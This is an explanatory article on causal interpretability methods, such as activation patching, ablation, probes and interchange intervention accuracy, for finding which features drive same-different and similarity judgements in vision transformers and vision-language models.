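# Causal methods for locating the features behind similarity judgements in neural networks

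## What a match judgement is and what it means for a feature to drive it

A match judgement is any output of a neural network that classifies two inputs, or two parts of one input, as the same or different, or that scores how similar they are. For example, a face-recognition system scores how alike two photographs are, a search engine scores a document against a query, and a vision model may report whether two shapes in a picture are identical. To explain such a judgement causally, an investigator runs the network, overwrites some of its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, and observes whether the judgement changes. The aim is to find out which features, meaning the properties of the input that the activations represent, produce the judgement.

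The simplest match judgement is the discrimination task, in which a network classifies two objects as the same or different. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, trained networks on images of two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The correct answer is "same" only if the objects match in both shape and colour, so a red square beside a blue square counts as different. The experimenter decides what counts as "same". Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, required a pixel-for-pixel match, but noted that two pictures of the same species of parrot could also be called "the same".

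In a relational match-to-sample (RMTS) task, the model must compare the results of two comparisons. In the version that Lepori and colleagues use, an image holds two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The answer for two red circles and two green triangles is therefore "same", although the pairs have no object in common. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, instead show a vision-language model two sample images with a nonsense label and ask which of two other images should get the same label. One candidate repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects; the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern. Since neither choice is strictly wrong, they report how often a model picks the relational match as a measure of bias, not accuracy.

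A paired encoder turns each input into a vector separately and computes a graded similarity score from the two vectors, usually as their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. A paired encoder that passes both inputs through the same weights is called Siamese. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text model that scores "Two men are singing" against "Three men are singing" at 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different number lowers it.

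### Activations, directions and subspaces

Most of these networks are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and square image patches in a vision transformer (ViT). It keeps a vector of several hundred numbers for each token, and the attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in each layer add to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. An attention head copies information from some tokens to others, in proportions it computes from products of the tokens' vectors. An MLP transforms the vector of one token at a time, so information about one object can reach the tokens of another object only through attention.

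A feature seldom corresponds to the activation of a single neuron. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes features as typically spread over many neurons, with different features sharing some of the same neurons. Investigators therefore look for directions in the space of possible activations. A direction is a fixed vector, and its dot product with the activations gives the strength of the feature. A property with many values, such as colour, may need several directions, which together span a subspace. An investigator can change the component of the activations in that subspace and leave the rest unchanged.

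An attribute feature represents a property of one item, for instance that the left-hand object is blue. A relation feature represents the result of comparing two items, such as "same", whatever the items are.

### Why no linear score can detect a match

Detecting that an object is red can be a linear operation: multiply the activations by fixed weights, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Detecting that two objects match cannot. Let the items a and b be single bits, and suppose that a linear score is to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones:

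score(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c

The score is c for the pair (0,0) and w₁ + w₂ + c for (1,1). It is w₂ + c for (0,1) and w₁ + c for (1,0). The matching pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the mismatched pairs:

score(0,0) + score(1,1) = score(0,1) + score(1,0)

The textbook chapter *The XOR Problem* states that a linear threshold can compute all 16 Boolean functions of two bits except equality and its negation, "exclusive or". The same limit applies when the items are vectors. A linear score on two vectors x and y has the form u·x + v·y + c, so for any two distinct items p and q, the scores of (p,p) and (q,q) have the same sum as the scores of (p,q) and (q,p). A score that was positive on both matching pairs and negative on both mismatched pairs would make the first sum positive and the second negative, so no weights can produce one. Moving the threshold only changes c, which leaves the two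 sums equal.

A non-linear operation must combine the items, but it can be simple. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that uses four hidden units to compare two-dimensional vectors a and b. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. The units receive a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂ and the negatives of both, so their outputs add up to |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero exactly when the vectors are equal.

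Four units also suffice for an approximate solution at any vector length, as Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show. If s(z) stands for the sum of the coordinates of z, their network computes

f(z, z′) = |s(z) + s(z′)| − ρ|s(z) − s(z′)|

with a positive weight ρ. For identical items the second term vanishes and f is positive. For two independent random items f is negative with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, which is about 94 per cent at ρ = 10 and approaches certainty as ρ grows.

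In a paired encoder, the final dot product supplies the non-linearity because it multiplies the two vectors. If bits are coded as −1 and +1, the product of two bits is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Opitz and colleagues point out that attributing the score to individual features is therefore not enough to explain it, and that it has to be traced to pairs of features, one from each input.

An investigator may thus be looking for any of three things: the attributes that the network compares, the place where it combines them, or the verdict that it stores afterwards. These are easy to confuse because intervening on any of them can turn "different" into "same", but their effects differ over many pairs. The effect of an attribute feature depends on the other item. Suppose the left object is red and the right one is blue. Writing "blue" into the left object's colour feature should produce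 "same", but the same edit should leave the verdict at "different" if the right object is green. Writing "same" into a relation feature, which stores the verdict, should have the same effect whatever the two colours are. Disabling the attention heads that carry the left object's colour to the right object's tokens would leave both colours intact in their original places but make the verdict insensitive to whether they match.

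A network could also solve the discrimination task by turning its comparison directly into an output, without keeping a reusable representation of "same". RMTS makes that harder because the network must compare the outcomes for the two pairs.

### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to read a property from activations. If a probe can tell from the activations at some layer that the left object is red, the information is present there, but later layers may not use it. Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes on the image vectors of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, before CLIP had been trained to compare objects. The probes separated "same" from "different" images with a median accuracy between 80 and 100 per cent, depending on the kind of object. By the argument above, some earlier non-linear step must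 have combined the objects. But CLIP was not yet making same-different judgements, so the information could not have been driving one.

Activation patching, ablation and steering change a network's activations and then let it finish its computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a patching procedure that applies directly to match judgements. The investigator picks two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, for example a source image with two blue squares and a base image with a red square and a blue one. The investigator runs the network on the source and saves its activations, then runs it on the base, replacing the activations at one chosen place, say the left object's tokens at the third layer, with the saved ones. The investigator then measures how far the output moves from "different" towards "same". Repeating this over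 layers and positions maps where the difference between the two images affects the output.

The choice of source determines what a patch can reveal. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the base is the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where a language model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. A patch does not test anything that the base and source have in common.

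Subspace patching is even narrower and can replace an object's colour while keeping its shape. If the investigator does not know which subspace holds the colour, distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn one. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches after which the output matches the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. It needs no source, but it is less precise because it removes everything the component carried, not just the property of interest. It can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting models that score text by preference, warns that zeroing does this by construction. Steering adds a direction to the activations. An investigator might add a candidate direction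 for "different" to the tokens of two identical objects and check whether the network then treats them as different.

Only interventions test whether a network uses a feature to make a match judgement. If no later layer depended on the feature, changing it with a patch, an ablation or a steering vector would not change the judgement, but a probe would still decode the feature just as accurately. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because an investigator can measure and set every variable exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

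### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary for a verdict, on a given set of inputs, if corrupting it alone destroys the verdict. It is sufficient if restoring it alone in a corrupted run brings the verdict back. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test noising and the second denoising, and they stress that the two can give sharply different results.

In the discrimination task, the verdict "same" requires two objects to match in both colour and shape. If the objects differ in both, patching in a matching colour should leave the verdict at "different", so a colour match is not sufficient for "same". If the objects are identical, patching a new colour into one of them should flip the verdict, so a colour match is necessary. An investigator who ran only the first test, which restores a match, might conclude that colour plays no part. The logic is reversed for "different",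 where a mismatch in either attribute is sufficient and neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that restoring one component at a time misses parts of an AND circuit, while corrupting one component at a time misses parts of an OR circuit.

Real networks contain OR structures such as backup heads, which partly compensate when an investigator disables another head. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. An ablation would then show only about 30 per cent of the head's normal contribution, so a weak effect is poor evidence that a component is inactive.

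Evidence of sufficiency can also mislead. Activations at a late layer already contain the results of all the earlier ones, so patching the whole of the last layer will always reproduce the source's answer. This shows that the verdict passes through that layer, but not where the network computed it. This is one reason to require several kinds of evidence together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists some: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit. Here, a feature drives a match judgement when changing that feature and little else changes the verdict in the way we would predict from the feature's supposed content.

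### How same-different became a test case

Psychologists debated whether animals can grasp sameness long before researchers studied the inner workings of vision transformers. B. F. Skinner held that a pigeon that picks the stimulus matching a sample has learned a chain of responses without grasping sameness. Later experiments contradicted his view. The review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes one in which pigeons saw two colour photographs in turn and earned a reward for pecking the second if it matched the first, or a white square if it did not. They learned the task and transferred it to new photographs. Bees, ducklings and crows can also tell same from different.

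RMTS is much harder. Children under six struggle with it, and in some studies the only great apes to succeed had language experience or special training. When animals succeed, sceptics suspect they are using a perceptual shortcut, such as responding to how varied a display looks.

There was a similar argument over neural networks. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks were a poor model of human reasoning, and in 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants generalised patterns of repetition that certain networks could not. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues accept that finding but trace it to how the networks encoded their inputs. If each object has its own input unit, the unit for a new object is zero throughout training, so its weights never change and the network's output for that object is arbitrary. With random vectors as inputs, a network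 with one hidden layer learned equality and applied it to vectors absent from its training data, with near-perfect accuracy after more than 1,000 examples.

The question came up again in vision research in 2018, when Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre found that convolutional networks had great difficulty judging whether objects in an image were the same or different. In 2023, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP-pretrained ViT on pairs of outlined squiggles, after which its median accuracy exceeded 95 per cent on three other kinds of object. But the same pretrained model fine-tuned on photographs of objects instead scored 50 per cent on squiggles, which is chance.

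Later work attributes much of the failure to training. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, found that convolutional networks that mostly stayed at chance under ordinary training succeeded under meta-learning, which seeks starting weights that let a network learn many tasks quickly. After meta-learning, a six-layer network reached about 95 per cent accuracy on most kinds of shape left out of its training. In Tong and Pehlevan's theory, the same architecture can learn different solutions depending on how much training changes its internal representations. Training that reshapes them yields a solution that needs few examples and generalises, while training that barely alters them yields one that needs exhaustive examples and is sensitive to irrelevant detail.

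Current models still vary in how often they choose the relational match. Minegishi and colleagues found that, without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose it in every trial and GPT-5.4-mini in only 32 per cent. Prompting the smaller model to reason step by step raised its rate to 83 per cent. There is no longer serious doubt that some networks can generalise a same-different relation. How they do it is harder to establish from accuracy, because very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, as Lepori and colleagues observe.

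## Choosing the task and the input pairs

An investigator can test an explanation of a match judgement only by predicting what a patch will do before running it. To get such predictions, the investigator writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. For the discrimination task, Lepori and colleagues use an algorithm with three steps:

1. Extract the shape and the colour of each object.
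2. Compare the two shapes, and compare the two colours.
3. Return "same" if both comparisons find a match, and "different" otherwise.

Each intermediate variable in the algorithm represents a claim about what the network stores. For example, the network may store the left object's colour in some part of its activations. If so, replacing that part should change the network's answer whenever replacing the colour would change the algorithm's answer. For RMTS, the algorithm runs all three steps on each pair and then compares the two results.

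The network's outputs on ordinary images cannot confirm that it uses the algorithm. The 16 shapes and 16 colours make 256 possible objects. A network could produce the same outputs by treating each object as a whole and checking whether the same one appears twice, without ever representing colour separately from shape.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) met this problem in a small network they trained on a symbolic version of RMTS. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, each coded as a random vector, and the correct output is (w = x) = (y = z). They considered three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes both equalities and compares them. The second stores only the left-hand equality. The third stores only the identity of w and leaves every comparison to the last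 step.

Patching can distinguish these algorithms. For example, the base could be (A, A, B, B), for which the answer is "same", and the source (A, C, D, D). If the patch replaces the left-hand equality, the left pair changes from equal to unequal and the answer should become "different". If the patch replaces the identity of the first object, A is replaced with A and the answer should stay "same". In a network with 16 units per layer, Geiger and colleagues found patches to the first layer that matched 100 per cent of the two-equality algorithm's predictions. The best match was 52 per cent, close to guessing, for the algorithm that stores only the first object, and 90 per cent for the one that stores only the left-hand equality. The 90 per cent result is not evidence against the two-equality algorithm, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left-hand one.

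### A worked pair

Suppose the base input shows a red square and a blue square, so the answer is "different". The investigator hypothesises that the network stores each object's colour separately from its shape, and wants to change the red square's stored colour to blue so that the network answers "same".

A source showing a blue circle beside a green triangle is a better choice than one showing two blue squares. With two blue squares, transferring the colour would produce "same", but so would transferring the whole object or copying the source's answer. The circle and triangle avoid this problem. Copying their answer would change nothing, because it is "different", like the base's. Transferring the whole blue object would put a blue circle beside the base's blue square, so the answer would still be "different".

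One more rival remains: the patch might disrupt the network so badly that it outputs "same" whatever the colours are. The investigator therefore needs a reverse test, which starts from two blue squares, takes its source activations from an image of two red squares, and should end in "different". The predictions are:

| What the patch transfers | Blue circle into the red square | Red square into a blue square |
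|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | blue square, blue square: "same" | red square, blue square: "different" |
| Shape alone | red circle, blue square: "different" | blue square, blue square: "same" |
| Whole object | blue circle, blue square: "different" | red square, blue square: "different" |
| Source image's verdict | "different" | "same" |
| Nothing | "different" | "same" |

Only a patch that transfers colour alone changes the answer in both tests. The reverse test would be weak by itself because any mismatch makes the correct answer "different", so a patch that moves the whole object also passes. To test shape, the investigator swaps the roles of colour and shape. For example, the base could be a red square and a red circle, and the same blue circle would supply the shape.

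Lepori and colleagues build their discrimination pairs on this principle. To test colour, they use training images whose objects differ only in colour as bases. For each base, they choose a source that has the same label and contains the required colour. Random sampling would seldom produce a suitable base, because the 256 objects form 32,640 pairs of distinct objects and only 1,920 of these (about 6 per cent) share a shape and differ in colour.

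### A copied label can look like a transferred colour

The RMTS pairs in the same study lack part of this protection. To make a source, Lepori and colleagues change the colour or shape of one object in the base image. They then patch that attribute into an object in the other pair. If the patch works, it reverses the relation within that pair, which always reverses the correct answer for the whole image. But the edit that makes the source can also reverse the source's own correct answer.

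For example, suppose the base image contains two red circles and two green triangles. Both pairs match, so the answer is "same". The source is the same image with one circle recoloured blue, so its answer is "different". Patching "blue" into one of the base's triangles should also produce "different", but so would a patch that copied only the source's answer and no colour.

Suppose the base contains a mismatched pair, a red circle and a green square, and a matching pair of green triangles. The answer is "different" because only one pair matches. In the source, the circle is blue instead of red, so its pair is still mismatched and the answer is still "different". Patching "blue" into one of the base's triangles should produce "same", because neither pair would then match. Copying the source's verdict would wrongly give "different".

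Copying succeeds whenever the source object came from a matching pair. In a quarter of the images both pairs match, and copying always works. In half of them one pair matches, and copying works half the time. In the remaining quarter neither pair matches, and copying never works. The expected score is therefore

¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × 0 = ½

Lepori and colleagues report this leak and suggest it may explain why their RMTS scores stay at around 50 per cent in the deeper layers. A score of 50 per cent in those layers does not mean that half the colour transfers succeed. On their discrimination pairs, where base and source always have the same label, copying would score zero.

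An investigator can tell copying from guessing by splitting the pairs according to whether the copied label would be correct and scoring each group separately. Copying would score 100 per cent in one group and zero in the other, guessing would score about 50 per cent in both, and a real transfer of colour would score highly in both.

The input pair can also be chosen to avoid the leak. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give an example with the base (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Each input has one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so the answer to both is "different". Replacing either of the base's relations with the source's corresponding relation gives two matches or two mismatches, which changes the answer to "same". Neither input has that answer, so copying an answer from one of them cannot produce it.

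### Controls in the stimuli

A network might also solve the task through a shortcut in the images. If all red objects had identical pixels, it could compare a single pixel from each object. Lepori and colleagues therefore draw the red, green and blue values of every pixel from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 and, for "red", means of 233, 30 and 90. They redraw the values for each image, so two red objects look alike but have different pixels. They also shift each object by a few random pixels within its allotted space.

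Each object lies entirely within one image patch, or within exactly four if the model uses smaller patches, so the investigator knows which tokens to overwrite to change one object. This holds at least in early layers, before attention has moved much information between objects. The training, validation and test sets each contain 3,200 "same" and 3,200 "different" images, so a network that always gave one answer would score 50 per cent.

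Patching can explain how a network compares inputs only if the network compares them successfully. After fine-tuning, the CLIP model scored 99.3 per cent on discrimination test images and 98.3 per cent on RMTS. A ViT without pretraining scored 80.5 and 50.1 per cent, so it has no successful RMTS comparison for patching to explain.

A model can be accurate on simple images and still fail on more realistic ones. DINOv2, another pretrained ViT, scored 99.5 per cent on the discrimination images, slightly above CLIP. Lepori and colleagues then tested both models, without further training, on 1,024 photorealistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table. CLIP scored 93.9 per cent, but DINOv2 scored 48 per cent, about chance. A mechanism found with coloured shapes may therefore not carry over to more natural images.

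Vision-language models need other controls, because they can favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the pictures. In the main experiment of Minegishi and colleagues, each image holds three objects that vary in colour and size. Each attribute follows one of five patterns, such as "outer two alike, middle one different", giving 25 relations and 729 distinct trials. The relational match has a shape that appears in neither sample and, where possible, new colours and sizes. The object match reuses the samples' objects, so a model that chose by resemblance to the samples would pick the object match.

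Minegishi and colleagues run each trial twice, with the relational match once as image A and once as image B, and they vary the nonsense label among five strings such as "XXX" and "QQQ". A model that always answers "A" then picks the relational match exactly half the time, so a rate of 50 per cent can come from a preference for one letter. A rate well below that indicates a preference for familiar objects. InternVL3-8B, a mid-sized model, picked the relational match in only 28.9 per cent of trials.

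This design still contained a shortcut. Every sample used a single shape, as did the relational match, but the object match mixed shapes. A model could have picked the relational match because it had only one shape, without noticing the pattern. When Minegishi and colleagues rebuilt the object match from a single shape, the rates of six models changed by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that those six did not rely on the shortcut, but five of them had already scored almost 100 per cent, and the test did not include the weaker models, which might rely more on shortcuts.

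Another test used a relation that does not depend on colour or size patterns. The samples might show three red squares and three blue triangles, with three green circles as the relational match and five red squares as the object match. GPT-5.4, which had chosen the relational match every time in the main experiment, chose it in 82.5 per cent of these trials. Harder relations are useful because researchers cannot see which changes to the stimuli would help a model that already scores 100 per cent.

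Noise can make a stimulus ambiguous. When Minegishi and colleagues added random offsets to each object's colour and size, the relational rate fell. The size noise had a standard deviation of at most 8 pixels, and small, medium and large objects differed by at least 25 pixels, so the size categories stayed recognisable. But the colour noise had a standard deviation of up to 80 on the 0–255 scale, and from 40 upwards the colours became visibly ambiguous. At those levels a model may fail because it cannot tell which objects share a colour, even if its method of comparing them is sound.

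### Scoring the patches

For N pairs of base and source, the formula for interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = aᵢ]

Here ŷᵢ is the network's output after patch i, aᵢ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to its variable, and 1[…] is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*.

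The flip rate ignores the algorithm and counts how often the verdict changes. If yᵢ is the verdict before the patch,

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

What counts as chance depends on how many of the pairs should flip. If the network answers every base correctly and its verdicts are evenly split, the expected scores are:

| Score and type of patch | Every pair should flip | Half the pairs should flip |
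|---|---|---|
| IIA, patch has no effect | 0% | 50% |
| IIA, patch makes verdicts random | 50% | 50% |
| IIA, patch works as predicted | 100% | 100% |
| Flip rate, patch has no effect | 0% | 0% |
| Flip rate, patch makes verdicts random | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate, patch works as predicted | 100% | 50% |

Every patch should flip the verdict in the discrimination pairs of Lepori and colleagues, so an IIA of 50 per cent means that the patch has an effect, though perhaps only a damaging one. If half the pairs should keep their verdict, a patch with no effect could also score 50 per cent. Pairs that should keep their verdict are still useful because they expose patches that change it indiscriminately.

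Both scores miss a patch that moves the network most of the way towards the other verdict. The logit margin registers such partial effects. Logits are the raw scores from which a network computes the probabilities of its possible answers, and the margin is

m = logit("same") − logit("different")

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "same" to the probability of "different", so it is positive when "same" is more probable and negative when "different" is. The effect of a patch is Δm, the margin after the patch minus the margin before it. A patch with no effect gives a Δm of zero, but there is no equivalent of the 50 per cent chance level, because the size of the margin varies between networks. One way to set a scale is to divide Δm by the difference between the margins of typical "same" and "different" images.

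The meaning of a margin's sign depends on the design. Minegishi and colleagues measure logit("A") − logit("B") on a base where A is the relational match, and patch in activations from a run where B is. A negative change therefore means that the patch moved the model away from the base's relational match. If B had been the match in the base, a negative change would have meant that the patch moved the model toward it.

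### Why average effects can cancel

Match judgements make signed averages especially treacherous. Suppose a network's margin is +2 for every "same" image and −2 for every "different" one, and that patching the colour of one object flips every verdict. For a base that starts as "different", Δm is +4. For a base that starts as "same", it is −4. Over 500 bases of each kind, the mean effect is

(500 × 4 + 500 × (−4)) / 1,000 = 0

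The flip rate is still 100 per cent. An investigator who ranked components by mean effect would discard the one that carries the colour.

The effects cancel because the effect of changing one input depends on the other. For example, when the left of two squares is red, replacing "red" with "blue" changes the verdict to "same" if the right square is blue, changes it from "same" to "different" if the right square is red, and has no effect if the right square is any of the other 14 colours. If all 16 colours are equally common on the right, the two changes balance, so "blue" has no average effect on the verdict even though the verdict depends on it.

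Averaging the absolute size of Δm avoids the cancellation, but it also gives a positive result for a patch that pushes the margin about at random. A better remedy is to multiply each change by its predicted direction:

aligned effect = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢΔmᵢ

where dᵢ is +1 if the algorithm predicts a move towards "same" and −1 if it predicts a move towards "different". In the example the aligned effect is 4, whereas random pushes would average out to about zero. It also helps to report the two directions separately. In the worked tests above, a patch that moved the whole object would succeed on every base that starts as "same" and fail on every base that starts as "different", and its overall IIA of 50 per cent would look like guessing.

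## Finding the layers, positions and attention heads involved

Well-chosen input pairs determine what a patch should do, but the investigator still has to find where in the network to apply it. In a CLIP ViT with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, patching every head separately on 1,000 pairs takes 144,000 runs, not counting those that supply the source activations. Patching each layer as a whole takes 12,000. Recording attention patterns, or the similarity of activations between images, takes one ordinary run per image and covers all layers at once. These measurements can only suggest places to look, but it makes sense to start with them and then patch layers, positions within layers and finally single heads.

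### Where the heads attend

Since only attention moves information between objects, a comparison should leave a trace in where the heads attend. In 2024, Lepori and colleagues scored every head in their fine-tuned ViTs by how much it attends outside the object it starts from. They ran each model on 500 "same" and 500 "different" images. For each object, they added up the share of attention that its image patches give to other objects and to the background. They left out the CLS token, a special token that gathers information for the final classification. A head's score is

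score = average over images of max(outside₁, outside₂)

where outside₁ and outside₂ are the shares for the two objects. If a head directs 20 per cent of the left object's attention outside that object and 40 per cent of the right object's, it scores 0.4 on that image. A score near 0 marks a "local" head and a score near 1 a "global" one.

In CLIP, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads dominate the second half. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair rises steadily to a peak at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in RMTS. In RMTS, attention between the two pairs peaks after layer 5, so the peaks follow the order of the hypothesised algorithm. Lepori and colleagues call the earlier layers the perceptual stage and the later ones the relational stage, though some of their other ViTs don't show this division.

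The global score includes attention to the background, so a high score is not in itself a sign of comparison. From about layer 4, the object tokens attend increasingly to a set of background tokens, which after layer 6 receive nearly all the attention that leaves the objects. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network may continue its processing in these background tokens. If so, a patch limited to the object tokens would miss the later part of the comparison.

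Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it copies from them or whether later layers use that information. A ranking of heads by attention also depends on which tokens the investigator measures attention from. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, by their attention to the part of an image that a question asks about. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared at least 96 of their top 100 heads. But when they measured attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt, a median of only 49 heads stayed in the top 100.

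Kadir and Sonntag then blocked each set of heads from attending to the image. No set chosen by attention from the last token mattered more than random heads from the same layers, but blocking two sets chosen by attention from the question's words did more damage than blocking any of 250 random sets. They needed this intervention to tell which way of choosing heads had found useful ones.

### Which vision-language models choose the relational match

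Minegishi and colleagues carry out the whole search in vision-language models, from measuring behaviour to identifying single attention heads. For a selection of their models, the table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the relational match. In the numerical-equality trials, the match and the samples have only their number of objects in common.

| Model | Colour and size patterns, answering directly | Colour and size patterns, reasoning step by step | Numerical equality, answering directly |
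|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 99.8 | 82.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 | – |
| InternVL3-38B | 100 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9 | 51.7 | 25.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7 | 100 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3 | 74.9 | – |
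| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 | – |

Larger models in a family usually choose the relation more often. Models also choose it more often when each image contains more objects. InternVL3-14B chose it 10 per cent of the time with two objects and 83 per cent with twenty. Step-by-step reasoning greatly raises the rate for most of the weaker models, but slightly lowers it for Qwen3.5-4B and 9B.

Minegishi and colleagues examined Gemma-4-26B most closely. The model almost always chooses the relational match for colour and size patterns but does little better than chance on numerical equality. The mechanism behind its 99.7 per cent rate of relational matches may therefore be specific to patterns like those of colour and size.

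### How each layer groups the images

Representational similarity analysis asks which inputs a layer represents alike. At each layer, Minegishi and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each of the four images and computed the cosine similarity between every two images. They then correlated these six similarities with two target patterns:

| Images compared | Relational target | Object target |
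|---|---|---|
| The two samples | 0 | 0 |
| Each sample and the relational match | 1 | 0 |
| Each sample and the object match | 0 | 1 |
| The relational match and the object match | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the early layers fit the object target better and the later layers fit the relational target better. The switch happens about 45 per cent of the way through the 4B model and 30 per cent through the 9B model. Qwen3.5-0.8B never switches, and its correlation stays at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with the object target and about −0.6 with the relational target throughout.

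The two scores are partly tied together by arithmetic. Each target has two ones among its six entries, so its mean is 1/3 and its variance 2/9. The ones never coincide, which makes the covariance −1/9 and the correlation between the targets

r = (−1/9) / (2/9) = −1/2

A layer that fitted the object target perfectly would thus score −0.5 on the relational target, even if a smaller part of its activations held plenty of information about the relation. The 0.8B model's strongly negative relational scores therefore provide little information beyond its high object scores.

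Similarity can be only loosely connected to behaviour. The grouping in that small model's layers favours the object match, but the model chose each candidate half the time. In the larger models, late layers might also be grouping the images by whether their shapes are uniform, since only the object match mixes shapes. The control for that shortcut covered six models' choices but not the similarity scores.

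The scores and the models' behaviour change together when the stimuli change. Adding objects widened the largest gap between the relational and object scores in six models, and in five of them the correlation between that gap and the number of objects was at least 0.75. Varying object sizes at random within their categories narrowed the average gap in the late layers of Gemma-4-E4B from 0.24 to 0.15, and the model's relational rate fell from 78 to 69 per cent. This makes it more plausible that the late layers matter for the choice, but both changes to the stimuli could also have affected the choice in some other way.

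### Patching layers and positions

Patching all of an image's tokens before the first attention layer is the same as swapping the images, so it must transfer the source's answer. The depth at which the patch stops working is informative, because by then other tokens have received the information needed for the answer.

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, applied patching to scatter plots. Two of their tasks require comparing points, either to estimate the distance between two of them or to find the highest or lowest one. In the image encoders of three models, they patched the tokens that contained the points and, separately, all the other tokens. At layer 0, patching the points' tokens always transferred the source's answer. In deeper layers, its success rate fell relative to that of patching the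 whole layer, and patching either group of tokens alone worked less well than patching both together. An investigator who patches only the compared objects' tokens will therefore underestimate how much the deeper layers contribute.

Information from the image may also pass through the question's tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patching the image tokens, the question's tokens and the final token separately at each layer, using pairs of images that give different answers to the same question. The information went directly from the image tokens to the final token when the task was to recognise an object, but sometimes went through the question's tokens when the task was to locate one, depending on the data.

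In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) asked four vision-language models which side of an image had more dots. They replaced all the image tokens at one layer with those from a matched image in which the other side had more. As a control, they used tokens from an unrelated image with the same answer as the original. In the early and middle layers, tokens from the matched image moved the models' scores towards that image's answer more often than the control tokens did, but this advantage was less consistent at the last layer tested. The results rest on only 18 to 24 usable pairs per model, and the measure counts how often the scores moved, not how often the answer changed. Patching all the image tokens together also cannot separate the effects of the dots on each side.

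Xu and colleagues found that probes could still decode the answers to some of their tasks from late image tokens where patching no longer had a consistent effect. Information can also go unused at the final token, where the model gives its answer. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) marked one of four squiggles in a first image and asked models which of four labelled squiggles in a second image was the same. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 per cent correctly, while a probe at the answer position reached 64 per cent. Removing or amplifying the subspace that the probe read changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The result of the comparison had reached the answer position, but the model was not using the copy that the probe found.

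### From layers to heads

Two tasks can depend on the same layers without sharing a mechanism, so a search over layers alone can wrongly suggest a common one. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports the effects of patching individual attention heads on two tasks, locating objects and judging the spatial relation between them. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the strongest effects for both tasks were around layers 11 to 16, but largely in different heads.

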